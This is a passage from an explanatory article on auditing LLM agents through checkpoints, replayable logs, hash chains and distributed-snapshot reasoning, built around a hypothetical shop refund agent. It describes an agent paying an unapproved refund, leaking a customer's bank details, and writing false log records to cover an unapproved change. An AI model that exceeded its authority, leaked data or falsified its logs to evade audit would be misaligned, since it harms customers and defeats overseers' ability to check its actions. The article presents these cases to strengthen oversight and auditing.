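| Nondeterministic replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 |
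| Unrecorded external effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

The results for internal state follow from what each system saves. LangGraph and CrewAI omit the files, so the restored conversation often disagrees with them, but the parts they do save come from one moment and agree with each other. Hermes restores an old version of the files and removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, so its inconsistency figure may depend heavily on which option the user chooses. E2B copies files and memory together and had neither problem, but external changes still caused mismatches in 55 of its runs.

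Wu, Li and colleagues caution that these figures do not rank the systems by safety, because the systems save at different times. The researchers had E2B save after every tool call, for example, whereas a developer might ask for a checkpoint once an hour. They also counted state as relevant if changing it could alter the task's result or make the task fail, which means many of the failures would have done little harm. CrewAI's zero for external mismatches is hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to CrewAI saving at the start of a task, before the agent depends on anything external, but elsewhere says the checkpoints come at the end.

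Unrecorded external effects occurred in only 2.3% of runs, largely because few of the tasks acted on outside services, as a refund agent does all day. In a separate test, the researchers built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first, so changing the order did not solve the problem.

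The wording of saved text can also cause mismatches. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' state whose meaning depended on when somebody read them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If a saved note says that the current balance covers the refund, an auditor can't check it without knowing the balance and when the agent wrote the note. A note that account X held £130 at 10:05 would avoid this problem.

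### Fuller copies and what they cost

Saving a whole sandbox after every step slows agents down when many of them share a machine. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 sandboxes on one server. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took up to 3.78 times as long to finish its tasks because the saves competed for disk access.

The Crab system saves a checkpoint only when it finds a change worth saving. A monitor in the operating system records which files and programs the agent's commands have affected. When the agent sends its next request to the model, Crab checks what has changed since the last checkpoint and saves the files, the programs' memory, both or neither. It copies the data while the agent waits for the model's reply. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it until the copy is complete.

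Between 70% and 87% of turns needed no checkpoint, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Wu, Chang and colleagues labelled 2,063 turns by hand to test the monitor, and it missed no change that mattered. They also replayed tasks the agents had already solved, crashing each one once at a random point. Every run with Crab recovered correctly, and completion times stayed within 1.9% of those for runs with no crashes and no checkpointing.

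A saved conversation often leaves out state that an agent needs to continue. With the comparison method that restored only the conversation, agents in that test succeeded in 8% to 13% of tasks. Restoring the files as well was enough for every code-repair task, where success depended on the final files. It was enough for only 28% to 42% of the command-line tasks, because many depended on programs that were running at the time of the crash.

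When the agent itself runs inside the sandbox, its memory changes on almost every turn, so Crab doesn't save a checkpoint for those changes alone. A checkpoint may therefore combine the agent's memory from after turn 2 with the files from after turn 3. On a restart, Crab feeds the agent cached replies from the model until its memory matches the files, without repeating its actions. This works well for recovery, but an auditor who opens such a checkpoint directly will find files that the agent doesn't seem to have written yet.

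DeltaBox, a system by Dong and colleagues, reduces the work of copying an agent's state by saving only what has changed. In the tasks they measured, a typical step changed about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the file contents. DeltaBox saves files and memory as a pair, after the agent finishes one action and before it starts the next. The pair can be restored only once the checkpoint is complete, so a crash partway through cannot leave a mismatched pair.

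A DeltaBox checkpoint takes about 11 milliseconds, which fits within the wait for the model's reply. A restore takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with 425 for E2B. In replays of twelve recorded searches where a coding agent repeatedly returned to an earlier state to try something else, DeltaBox added 1% to 2% to the time spent on model calls and actions, while E2B added 64% to 86%. Few deployed agents go back so often, so the difference would usually be smaller.

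DeltaBox achieves some of this speed by not saving the separate program that handles communication with the model, or any files outside the task's folder. A reply that has reached that program but not the agent is still in transit, so the checkpoint will miss it. To account for it, the auditor needs the program's records.

Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues that saves between tool calls, checkpoints the state of an outside service, such as a database, together with the files and running programs in the sandbox. To make one of these checkpoints, called statepoints, Planarian waits for unfinished commands to end, blocks new ones and freezes the sandbox. It then copies the sandbox and records how far the agent has got in its sequence of requests to the service. On system and database administration tasks, managing state this way added 1% to 3% to completion time, partly because Planarian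 can do much of the work while the agent waits for its model.

The outside half of a statepoint is usually a position in a list of requests, not a copy of the service's data. To return to that position, Planarian undoes the later requests in reverse order. For a database, it saves each row's old contents before the agent changes the row, and restores them if necessary. The prototype supports only database commands. Planarian also rejects any request it can't undo, which would rule out paying a customer.

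The method also assumes that nobody else changes the part of the service the agent uses. The company's two accounts don't meet this condition, because the purchasing agent also draws on them. A statepoint of the refund agent would show how far it had got in its requests to the accounts database, but an auditor could not work out the balances from those requests alone.

### Good enough to resume, good enough as evidence

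Even an exact and complete copy can be the wrong place to resume. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. Checkpoint A contains an approved version, and the newer checkpoint B contains an experimental edit that failed a required check. When a later tool call fails, the agent should go back to A, provided that the approval still applies and the operator's rules allow another attempt. The recovery software may instead restore B perfectly, and the agent may then repair the document. Checking the accuracy of the restore and the quality of the final document would not reveal that the rules had excluded B.

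Zhang and Liu showed that such mistakes can go unnoticed in controlled tests on files, using rules they supplied. The tests don't show how often the mistakes happen in practice. They propose that recovery software should distinguish the states it has saved from those it may reuse, decide whether and how the agent may continue, and follow that decision. It should also limit repeated attempts and keep the evidence for each decision.

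Once the agent has resumed from A, the operator has little reason to keep B, but an auditor may have no other record of what the agent did wrong. Some systems would soon delete B. Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project by default, and DeltaBox can discard states that a search can no longer return to. LangGraph and Cline set no default limit, and E2B keeps its snapshots until somebody deletes them.

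Evidence may also include actions that make no difference to a restart. Crab takes no checkpoint after a turn in which the agent only reads files, because a restart would lose nothing. An auditor therefore can't tell from the checkpoints whether the agent opened a customer's medical record, and would have to search the separate log in which Crab stores the agent's requests to the model and the replies.

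Restoring a checkpoint can also erase evidence if the software rolls back its records along with the agent's work. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a software layer for running agents. When an operator restores a checkpoint, the layer keeps its existing records of human decisions, model calls, audits and external effects, so an auditor can still see what happened between the checkpoint and the restore. The checkpoints omit active tasks and the state of outside services, so the auditor has to rely on the records for unfinished work.

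## Can an earlier state be rebuilt from logs?

Checkpoints show an agent only at the moments when the software saved one. If the refund agent paid a customer at 10:20 and the nearest checkpoints date from 10:00 and 10:30, neither shows what the agent had read when it decided to pay. An auditor can often fill the gap by reconstruction, on a separate machine, while the agent carries on working:

1. Load the last checkpoint from before the chosen moment.
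2. Apply the logged events one at a time, each after the events that caused it.
3. Stop at the chosen moment.

If s(i) is the state after *i* events and e(i) is the next event, each step has the form

s(i+1) = f(s(i), e(i))

where f is the rule that turns one state into the next. Suppose the checkpoint shows £100 in each of the accounts X and Y, and the log contains a £30 debit from Y, a £30 credit to X and a £120 payment from X. Applying the first two events gives £130 and £70, the balances just before the payment.

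Because clocks disagree, naming the stopping point by an event, such as "just before the model wrote the payment call", is safer than naming it by a time. The auditor then includes everything that caused that event, which gives a consistent cut. Concurrent events in different components can go in either order, since neither affects the other.

A log can record either changes or inputs. If it records changes, such as "X now holds £130", f only has to copy the new value. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents the work of a group of agents as a graph of tasks, assignments and evidence. It proves that if the log contains every permitted update and all its effects, every state can be rebuilt from the ordered record, apart from details declared unimportant in advance. In practice, recording every update and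 effect is difficult.

If the log records inputs, f is the agent's software, and the auditor runs it again. This is exact only under four conditions:

- The checkpoint contains all the state that the software uses.
- The auditor runs the same version of the software.
- The log is complete and in the right order.
- The log contains every input that could have been different, including model outputs, tool results, memory reads, clock readings and random numbers.

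### Message logging

Engineers developed the method of rebuilding state from logs to recover programs after a crash. Johnson and Zwaenepoel (1990), in *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing*, assume that a process behaves deterministically between one received message and the next. Its state then depends only on its starting state and the messages it has received. To recover a crashed process, the system loads its last checkpoint and feeds it the logged messages in their original order. The process sends its own messages again as it catches up, and the system ignores the duplicates.

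Some systems make a process wait until each incoming message is saved to disk. Others let it continue and save messages in batches, which is faster but can lose the most recent ones. Suppose a process has a checkpoint from just after message 4, and its log contains messages 5, 6 and 8. An auditor can rebuild its state after message 5 or 6, but not after 7 or 8, because message 7 is missing and it affected how the process handled message 8. A checkpoint taken after message 8 would let the auditor rebuild states from that point on.

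A gap in one agent's log can also affect the reconstruction of other agents. If the refund agent sent the purchasing agent an instruction after handling the lost message 7, the purchasing agent's state now depends on a refund agent state that nobody can rebuild. Johnson and Zwaenepoel call such a process an orphan. A recovery system returns the orphan to a state before the instruction arrived, which may create further orphans. An auditor doesn't roll back the live agent, but has to either end its reconstructed history before the instruction arrived or accept a history that includes the instruction without what caused it.

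Johnson and Zwaenepoel proved that the surviving records always determine a single latest consistent state that can be rebuilt. Any two consistent states that can be rebuilt can be combined by choosing the later version of each process. The combination is also consistent, because every message a chosen process has received came from a sender that is at least as far along in the combination as it was in the original state. Repeating this produces one state at least as late as all the others. Two auditors with the same records should therefore agree on how far a reconstruction can go.

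### Why asking the model again is a new experiment

A language model can reply differently to the same text, which violates the assumption of deterministic behaviour. Treating the model as an outside process, and its reply as a message the harness receives, solves this problem. During reconstruction, the auditor supplies the recorded reply instead of calling the model.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) calls sending the old text to the model again a new experiment, because the companies that host models can change them or redirect requests without notice. Even an unchanged model may give different replies to the same text. If the auditor repeats Tuesday's request ten times and the model pays the refund in seven, the auditor learns something about how the model tends to act now, but only the log can show what it did on Tuesday.

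The recorded text may also be only part of the model's input. Servers that run models often keep intermediate results from earlier text, called the KV cache, to avoid processing that text again. If an operator rolls back a conversation but the server keeps the old cache, text missing from the new request can still affect the reply. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the old cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session open across the rollback. A company that uses a commercial model may be unable to see the cache.

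### A refund decision with one record missing

Suppose the company tells the refund agent at the start of a long conversation that refunds above £100 need a manager's approval. The conversation outgrows the space for the model's input, so the harness has a model compress the first forty messages into a summary. Soon afterwards the agent pays a customer £120, and no manager has approved it. To rebuild what the agent had read, the auditor needs these records:

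| Record | What the auditor learns from it |
|---|---|
| Instructions, rule files and tool descriptions, with their versions | What the company told the agent to do |
| Messages, in the order in which the harness inserted them | What the customer asked for |
| The summary, with a list of the messages it replaced | How much of the early conversation the model could still see |
| Memory notes, as they were when the harness retrieved them | What the agent had kept from earlier cases |
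| Tool results, as returned | The order details and the balance of X |
| Clock readings given to the model | What the agent took to be the current date |
| Model version, settings and reply | The decision itself |

Without the summary, the auditor can still establish that the agent paid £120 without approval and that this broke the company's rule. But nobody can tell whether the rule was in the model's input when it wrote the payment call. The model failed to follow the rule if the summary included it, but if the summary left it out, the harness had stopped including it in the model's input, and replacing the model might not help.

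The auditor can't regenerate the summary, because a model wrote it. The full conversation begins with the rule, so a reader may wrongly assume that the model could still see the rule. A log of the exact text of every request would show what the model could see, but it would take up much more space because each request repeats most of the previous one.

If a log lacks information needed to rebuild an earlier state, adding other kinds of entries would not help, as with the missing approval field in the earlier example. Nian and colleagues prove this for any field that a policy check requires. They also distinguish covering an action from recording it in enough detail to rebuild it. A log that lists a database query without its arguments and results covers the query but does not show what the agent learned from it.

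They also argue that nobody can hold an agent system to account unless it preserves this kind of evidence. They studied what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone, using a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to the right agent. With all identity labels removed, its agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. The signal has to be in place beforehand, and an auditor can use it to identify which agent wrote a passage, but not what that agent had read or whether it followed a policy.

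### Recording what the harness changes

Shah and Kathrotia propose state-transfer auditing, which logs every point where the harness moves information between the model's input, the conversation history, long-term memory and the outside environment. Conventional logs mainly record prompts and tool calls, so they can miss what happened to the information in between.

In one cited set of tests, compression kept an average of only 17% of the constraints that users had set. Other tests examined consolidation, in which software merges notes in long-term memory. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source had placed on its use. For example, a customer's statement that "my refund is approved" could be recorded as fact.

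The scheme covers eight kinds of transfer. Three of them rewrite or restore the agent's own state:

| Transfer | What can go wrong | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| Compression of the conversation | The summary omits a rule or an order number | Which constraints and identifiers it kept or dropped, and where the full text is |
| Consolidation of memory | A note loses its source, or an outdated note survives | The original notes, the authority of each source, and which notes the new one replaces |
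| Rollback | Files return to an earlier state but other parts do not | The saved versions of files, conversation and memory, the matching server cache, and effects already committed |

Ordinary code can sometimes check whether compression kept a detail, for example by looking for the same order number before and after. Detecting a lost rule usually takes another model, because a good summary may state the rule in different words. The harness should also log that model's input and verdict, since the model can be wrong.

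Shah and Kathrotia built a test version and ran it on 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs had no fault, and each of the others contained one of six planted faults, such as a lost constraint or an approval that the agent reused after a rollback.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | False alarms in sound runs | Exact faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of agent activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
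| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks by ordinary code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the links that trace each piece of text to its source cut the rate of identifying the faulty step from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the before-and-after records of rewriting cut it to 83.3%. The researchers designed both the records and the faults, so the results are better evidence of which fields matter than of how often an audit of a real company would succeed.

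The records are small and quick to write. Writing one took a median of 12 to 82 microseconds, not counting any call to a checking model, and a thousand take up about half a megabyte. The original text needs separate storage, and agents that work from screenshots can produce hundreds of megabytes or more over a thousand transfers.

### Two systems for rebuilding runs

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system designed around logs. The system keeps facts, tasks, messages and other records in ten stores, and it normally adds new entries without changing or deleting old ones. Replaying the entries in order produces the current state. A separate log records each model call, tool call, safety decision and delegation to another agent.

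Brady reconstructs one episode from 28 March, in which the agent investigated a fault in its own record-keeping. The logs show six model calls and five tool calls over 56 seconds, the safety check on the input, and which model the system chose. Brady says that an auditor could rebuild the whole episode without access to the running system. This is a single example from one installation with one user. The installation operated on 19 days over a 23-day period and produced 24,035 entries in the detailed log, and its stores took up 41.3 MB.

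Springdrift also shows why a replay needs the original clock readings. By default, the confidence value of a stored fact halves every 30 days, and Springdrift calculates the current value when the agent reads the fact. If the agent stores a fact with a confidence of 0.8 and reads it immediately, it gets 0.8, but an auditor who replays the log 30 days later will get 0.4 unless the replay uses the original time.

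NovaFabric, an open-source recorder, saves each run as a folder of files that an auditor can inspect, compare with another run or, in some cases, replay. Its documentation labels every function by how finished it is. The names of the five replay modes are easy to misread, because only two of them run anything:

| Mode | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Opens the record for reading | Works today |
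| Semantic | Scores recorded replies by the similarity of their wording | Works today |
| Exact | Reports whether the run meets the conditions for exact repetition | Works today |
| Mocked | Runs the original command again with recorded model replies and some recorded tool results | Works today |
| Intervention | Runs it again with chosen changes | Experimental |

Mocked replay comes closest to the procedure at the start of this section. By default it ends with an error if the program makes a model call that the record doesn't contain or leaves a recorded reply unused, so an auditor learns that the replay has departed from the original run. Mocked replay can use recorded results from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, but support for other tools is experimental. It reports network connections without blocking them, so replaying the refund agent on a machine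 that can reach the payment provider would be unwise.

"Works today" means that the project has implemented, tested and released a function. Seyedkazemi Ardebili presents no new experiments and leaves a fresh evaluation of replay with recorded tool results to future work. The project has code to track whether all the partial records have arrived from a run spread over several machines, but the recorder doesn't call it yet. If the recorder fails, the agent normally continues and the record has a gap. An option to stop a run when the software cannot seal its record is only planned.

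Systems of this kind appear to be unusual. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on agents that carry information from one task to the next. It reports more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or deleting it, and describes rollback as the rarest capability. The collection covers a defined area and isn't meant to be complete, and publication counts don't show what companies have built privately.

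### Finding the decision in a very long log

A complete log may be too long for anyone to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that arranges a finished run on a timeline and links each entry to the original transcript. The tool uses ordinary code to extract recorded facts, such as when the harness compressed the conversation or started a sub-agent. It then uses language models to label what the agent was doing at each point.

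The timeline was tested on a run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them by sub-agents. The main agent produced 580 outputs, started sub-agents 79 times and had its conversation compressed eight times. On the timeline, a reviewer can see whether a change of activity came soon after a compression and then read the passages on either side. A new phase of work began within three steps of three of the eight compressions, which may be coincidence.

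The labels are much less certain than the recorded facts. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the 580 outputs five times and gave the same research-activity label every time for 474 of them, but it could have repeated the same mistake. Only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. Each output could have only one main label, so the method may have missed hypotheses formed during other work.

The tool also found 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written. A recorded read does not prove that the reader used the contents, and the purpose of 558 of these reads remained unclear. Similarly, the refund agent's log can prove that the harness put a rule in the model's input, but not that the rule affected the reply.

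### Checking the log itself

Reconstruction from an altered log can be precise and wrong. A common protection uses hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Each record is stored with a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the record and H is the hash function. If someone changes a £120 payment to £20 in record 50, the stored hash no longer matches. Nian and colleagues rank logs by four levels of protection: none, a rule that software may only add entries, a chain of hashes, and digital signatures that an outsider can check.

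Even with a hash chain, an operator who controls the whole log can change record 50 and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last ten records and leave a valid shorter chain. A live auditor can guard against both by copying the latest hash while the agent is working and keeping it elsewhere. Any later change to the records up to that point will then produce a mismatch.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that a signature proves only that the signer had a certain key, and that a timestamp is merely a claim unless the auditor has reason to trust the service that issued it. Hashes can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, so to find one, an auditor has to compare the log with evidence from outside it.

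Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a test that works in both directions. Every change in a chosen set of objects must match a logged action that was approved and succeeded, and every such action must match a change. The auditor records the objects before and after a run, lists the changes, and compares the operation and target of each with the log. The test can reveal four faults:

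- The agent changed something without going through the approval process.
- The log contains an action that never happened.
- The log reports success for an action that failed.
- The agent changed the wrong object.

Metere ran the test 27,000 times on simulated runs, some without faults and some with one of these four. It raised no false alarms and missed no faults. This mostly confirms that the program matches its definition, since the planted faults were ones it must catch by design. Metere also works for the company that developed the software under test.

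The comparison ignores the content of a change. If a manager approves a £120 payment to a customer and the agent pays that customer £210, the operation and target match, so the test passes. The comparison also misses an agent that only reads data it should not see. And if the agent can write to the log, it can make an unapproved change and add a false record to match. The log therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, as Shah and Kathrotia also require.

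In a live audit, the auditor must compare the log and the world at the same consistent cut. Otherwise, a payment made between the two readings will look like an unlogged change. The auditor must also include the purchasing agent's log, or that agent's payments from account X will look unexplained.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and in judging creditworthiness. An agent that only refunds shop customers would probably not count as high-risk. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use the system to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another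 law provides otherwise.

According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act doesn't require logs from which an auditor could rebuild an agent's state. A log of events could satisfy Article 12 without containing the summary the refund agent read. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for an agent with long-term memory. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the conversation a memory came from for as long as the memory exists, because a note an agent wrote in January can still influence a decision in December.

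## What does a snapshot prove?

Suppose the company suspects that its refund agent has emailed a customer's bank details to an outsider. An auditor takes a snapshot while the agent works, recording from 10:00 to 10:02, and the recorded state includes an email containing the details. The parts of that state may never have existed all at once, but the finding is still conclusive, because the email really was sent and nothing that happens later can change that.

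### Properties that stay true

Chandy and Lamport call a property stable if, once it is true in one global state, it is also true in every state the system can reach from there. Their examples include a computation that has finished and a set of deadlocked programs, where each is waiting for another and none can continue.

The system can reach the recorded state from its state when recording began, and can reach its state when recording ended from the recorded state. Two conclusions follow for a stable property:

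- If the property is true in the snapshot, it was true when recording ended.
- If the property is false in the snapshot, it was false when recording began. Had it been true then, it would have stayed true in the snapshot.

Suppose the agent can send data through either an email tool, which records its state at 10:00, or a web tool, which records its state at 10:02. If the agent emails the details at 10:01, neither record contains them. An auditor who finds the details in either record knows that they had left by 10:02, but an auditor who finds them in neither knows only that they had not left by 10:00. A single snapshot therefore can't show that no data had left, even by the time recording ended.

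Repeated snapshots can narrow down when the leak happened. If a snapshot from 10:00 to 10:02 doesn't contain the email and another from 10:30 to 10:32 does, the agent sent it between 10:00 and 10:32. The period starts at 10:00 rather than 10:02 because the agent may have sent the email during the first recording. Stable properties also remove one source of disagreement between auditors, because once one auditor has found the email, any consistent snapshot that starts later will contain it too.

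A snapshot can show a past action only if the system keeps evidence of it. If the email tool empties its list of sent messages every night, the next morning's snapshot won't show that the agent emailed out details the day before. A permanent counter of emails sent would still show that something had gone out, though not what it contained.

Whether a claim is stable can also depend on its wording. A deadlock ends if the database cancels one of the waiting transactions, so "the agents are deadlocked" is not strictly stable. Chandy and Lamport deal with such cases by numbering the phases of a computation, since "phase 3 has ended" remains true after phase 4 begins. An auditor can similarly replace "no refund is awaiting payment", which may be true at noon and false a minute later, with "the provider has paid refund 1042", which stays true even if the customer later returns the money.

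### Properties that come and go

Some audit questions are about conditions that rewording can't make stable. Suppose the refund agent gives an outside contractor permission to read a shared folder and later revokes it. The purchasing agent decrypts a file in that folder and later encrypts it again. The auditor wants to know whether the file was ever unencrypted while the contractor had permission, since the contractor could have read it then.

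A snapshot taken before the permission and file change, or after they change back, shows the permission closed and the file encrypted. A snapshot taken in between might show the permission open and the file readable even if the permission was never open while the file was readable, because it can record the two at different times.

Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, replaced the question with two that an observer can answer from the events and messages of a run:

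- Possibly: was the condition true at some point in at least one order of events consistent with what the observer recorded?
- Definitely: was it true at some point in every such order?

To answer them, the auditor considers every consistent cut. Each agent in the example takes two steps, so each can have taken none, one or both of them. If the agents exchange no messages, all nine combinations are consistent:

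| | File not yet decrypted | File readable | File encrypted again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission not yet opened | Start | Safe | Safe |
| Permission open | Safe | **Exposed** | Safe |
| Permission closed | Safe | Safe | End |

These cuts form a lattice because the events any two cuts share make a consistent cut, and so do the events of both combined. A possible history of the system is a path from the top left to the bottom right that moves one step right or down at a time. There are six such paths, and four go through the exposed cut. In one of the other two, the refund agent opens and closes the permission before the purchasing agent decrypts the file, and in the other, the purchasing agent decrypts and encrypts the file before the refund agent opens the permission. The answer is therefore "possibly" but not "definitely". Nothing makes the paths equally likely, so four paths out of six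 does not mean a probability of two thirds.

A "possibly" is still useful. Cooper and Marzullo note that if the condition is an error, its possibility almost certainly indicates a bug, even if the error did not occur in this run. Here, the agents' coordination doesn't protect the file, and slightly different timing could expose it in another run. The same reasoning applies to a rule that should hold in every state, such as that the accounts and the transfers between them add up to £200. A consistent snapshot with any other total shows that the rule can fail, whether or not the system was ever in that exact state.

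### How messages change the answer

Messages rule out some of the nine cuts. Suppose the refund agent opens the permission and tells the purchasing agent, which waits for this message before it decrypts the file. The purchasing agent then reports that the file is ready, and the refund agent waits for that report before it closes the permission. The events now have the order opening, decryption, closing. No consistent cut can include the decryption without the opening, or the closing without the decryption, which leaves six:

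| | File not yet decrypted | File readable | File encrypted again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission not yet opened | Start | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Permission open | Safe | **Exposed** | Safe |
| Permission closed | Ruled out | Safe | End |

Every path now goes through the exposed cut, so the file was definitely readable while the permission was open, no matter when the purchasing agent encrypted it again.

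Suppose instead that the only message goes from the refund agent to the purchasing agent after the permission has closed, and the purchasing agent waits for it before decrypting the file. Any cut that includes the decryption must then include the closing. Five cuts remain, on a single path down the left-hand column and then along the bottom row. The exposed cut isn't among them, so the exposure was impossible.

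For a longer log, an auditor would have a program search the paths. Cooper and Marzullo's method for "definitely" goes through the cuts level by level, where a cut's level is the number of events it contains. At each level, the program keeps only the cuts that the system could have reached without meeting the condition. If none remain, every path has met the condition and the answer is "definitely". In the example with no messages, two safe cuts remain at level 2, so the search continues to the end and the answer is no. In the example with two messages, the exposed cut is the only one at level 2, so the search stops there and the answer is "definitely".

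The program also has to tell which cuts are consistent. Each agent can keep a list of counters, one per agent, showing how many of that agent's events could have affected the state of the agent keeping the list. It sends the list with every message, and the receiver updates its own list. In the example with two messages, the purchasing agent's list after decryption is (1, 1), because its state could have been affected by one step of its own and one by the refund agent. A cut that combines this state with the refund agent's state at (0, 0) is inconsistent, because it contains the effect of a step that the refund agent hasn't taken.

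A "definitely" result can establish that a condition was true at some point without identifying the state in which it was true. Suppose two agents each finish a task without exchanging messages. One step must come first, so at some point exactly one agent had finished, but no one can tell from the events which one.

### Using clocks, or making the agents wait

Without messages between the agents, an auditor can't establish from causal order alone that the permission was open while the file was readable, however long each lasted. Even if the permission was open from 10:00 to 11:00 by the refund agent's clock and the file was readable from 10:20 to 10:40 by the purchasing agent's, the auditor could conclude only that the two "possibly" overlapped.

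Clocks can settle such cases if the auditor knows how wrong they can be. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* (Stoller, 2000) uses approximately synchronised clocks to distinguish events that definitely happened in a given order from those that only possibly did. It also adds a stricter category than "possibly" or "definitely", for a condition that was definitely true in one specific global state. If neither agent's clock is ever wrong by more than a minute, the permission had opened by 10:01 and the file was still encrypted until at least 10:19, so the overlap is certain. But if the refund agent closed the permission at 10:20 by its clock and the purchasing agent decrypted the file at 10:20 by its own, the auditor can only answer "possibly".

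Repeated snapshots can sometimes prove that the permission was open while the file was readable, even without accurate clocks. Suppose the permission has a counter that rises each time an agent opens it, and the auditor takes three snapshots, each starting after the previous one finishes. If the permission is open in the first and third snapshots with the same count, it stayed open between them. If the file is readable in the second snapshot, the two must have overlapped. More often, snapshots will miss a short exposure. If the auditor takes one snapshot every ten minutes, at times unrelated to the exposure, the chance of catching a 30-second exposure is about 5%.

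Cooper and Marzullo also describe a way to detect that a condition is true now, which they call "currently". Each component tells a monitor about changes that could affect the condition. Before taking a step that could make the condition false, the component notifies the monitor and waits. The monitor collects all the reports sent up to that point, checks the condition and lets the component continue.

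Making agents wait during an audit requires little computation but interferes with the system, and it would be a poor choice for the shared folder. The refund agent would have to delay closing the permission, and the purchasing agent might decrypt the file in the meantime. The audit would then have caused the exposure it was meant to detect. Cooper and Marzullo warn that blocking components can make a condition more or less likely. For a dangerous condition, it is better to read the log afterwards or prevent the combination.

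### How many cuts there are

The nine cuts in the example fit in a small table, but the number of cuts grows quickly. If *n* components each have *k* events, each component can be at any of *k* + 1 points in its history, so there are up to (*k* + 1)ⁿ cuts. For ten agents with twenty events each, that is up to 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion. A program that checked a million cuts a second would need more than six months to check them all.

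Messages between components rule out some combinations of their states. Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu (2000) say in *Efficient Detection of Global Properties in Distributed Systems Using Partial-Order Methods* that the worst cases can occur when components communicate little. This is a problem for auditing agents that mostly work alone and interact only through a shared database. Cooper and Marzullo save some work by having each component report only events that could change the answer. For example, an agent wouldn't report an email to a customer if the question is whether the file was readable.

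Better programming can't remove the difficulty in general. Chase and Garg (1995), in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem*, proved that finding a consistent cut with a given property is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The problem can be just as hard when the conditions look simple. Suppose the auditor has a list of either-or conditions, such as "either the refund agent or its receipt checker has a permission open", and wants to know whether all of them could have been true together. *On Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Computations* (2001) proves that this is NP-complete in general, even if no component appears in more than one condition.

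The question about the shared folder is much easier, because it is a conjunction of local conditions. "The permission is open" depends only on the refund agent, and "the file is readable" only on the purchasing agent. An auditor can look for a possible overlap without listing every cut:

1. For each component, list the periods in which its own condition was true, in order.
2. Take the earliest remaining period from each list.
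3. If one of these periods had to end before another began, discard the one that ended. It also ended before every later period on the other component's list.
4. Repeat until the chosen periods could all have overlapped, in which case the answer is "possibly", or until a list is empty, in which case the overlap was impossible.

Vijay Garg and Brian Waldecker published an algorithm of this kind in 1994. Stoller and colleagues give a more general one with the same worst-case growth, in proportion to *n*² times the number of states each component passes through. For ten agents with twenty events each, that is on the order of 2,000 operations instead of 17 trillion. In Stoller and colleagues' tests on two examples, their approach ran more than 700 times and more than 70 times as fast as a search through every cut. In *Distributed Algorithms for Detecting Conjunctive Predicates* (1995), Garg and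 Chase divide the work among the components instead of sending everything to a central program. Their methods find the first consistent cut in which all the local conditions are true, which would show an auditor how early the exposure could have begun.

Agents that run several tool calls in parallel complicate this. Suppose the refund agent's harness starts two calls together, one to close the permission and one to tell the purchasing agent to go ahead. Neither call waits for the other, so the permission may close after the file becomes readable, even if the harness logs the closing first. An auditor who treats that log as a single sequence would place the closing before the message, and therefore before the decryption, and wrongly conclude that the exposure was impossible.

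*Addressing False Causality while Detecting Predicates in Distributed Programs* (Tarafdar and Garg, 1997) extends the model of events so that one component can contain independent lines of activity. In this model, even detecting conjunctions of local conditions is NP-complete in general, although efficient methods exist for some cases. This is a reason for auditors to have the harness log when each call started and finished, and which calls waited for which, because the order of lines in a file isn't enough to show that an exposure was impossible.

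### Did approval come before payment?

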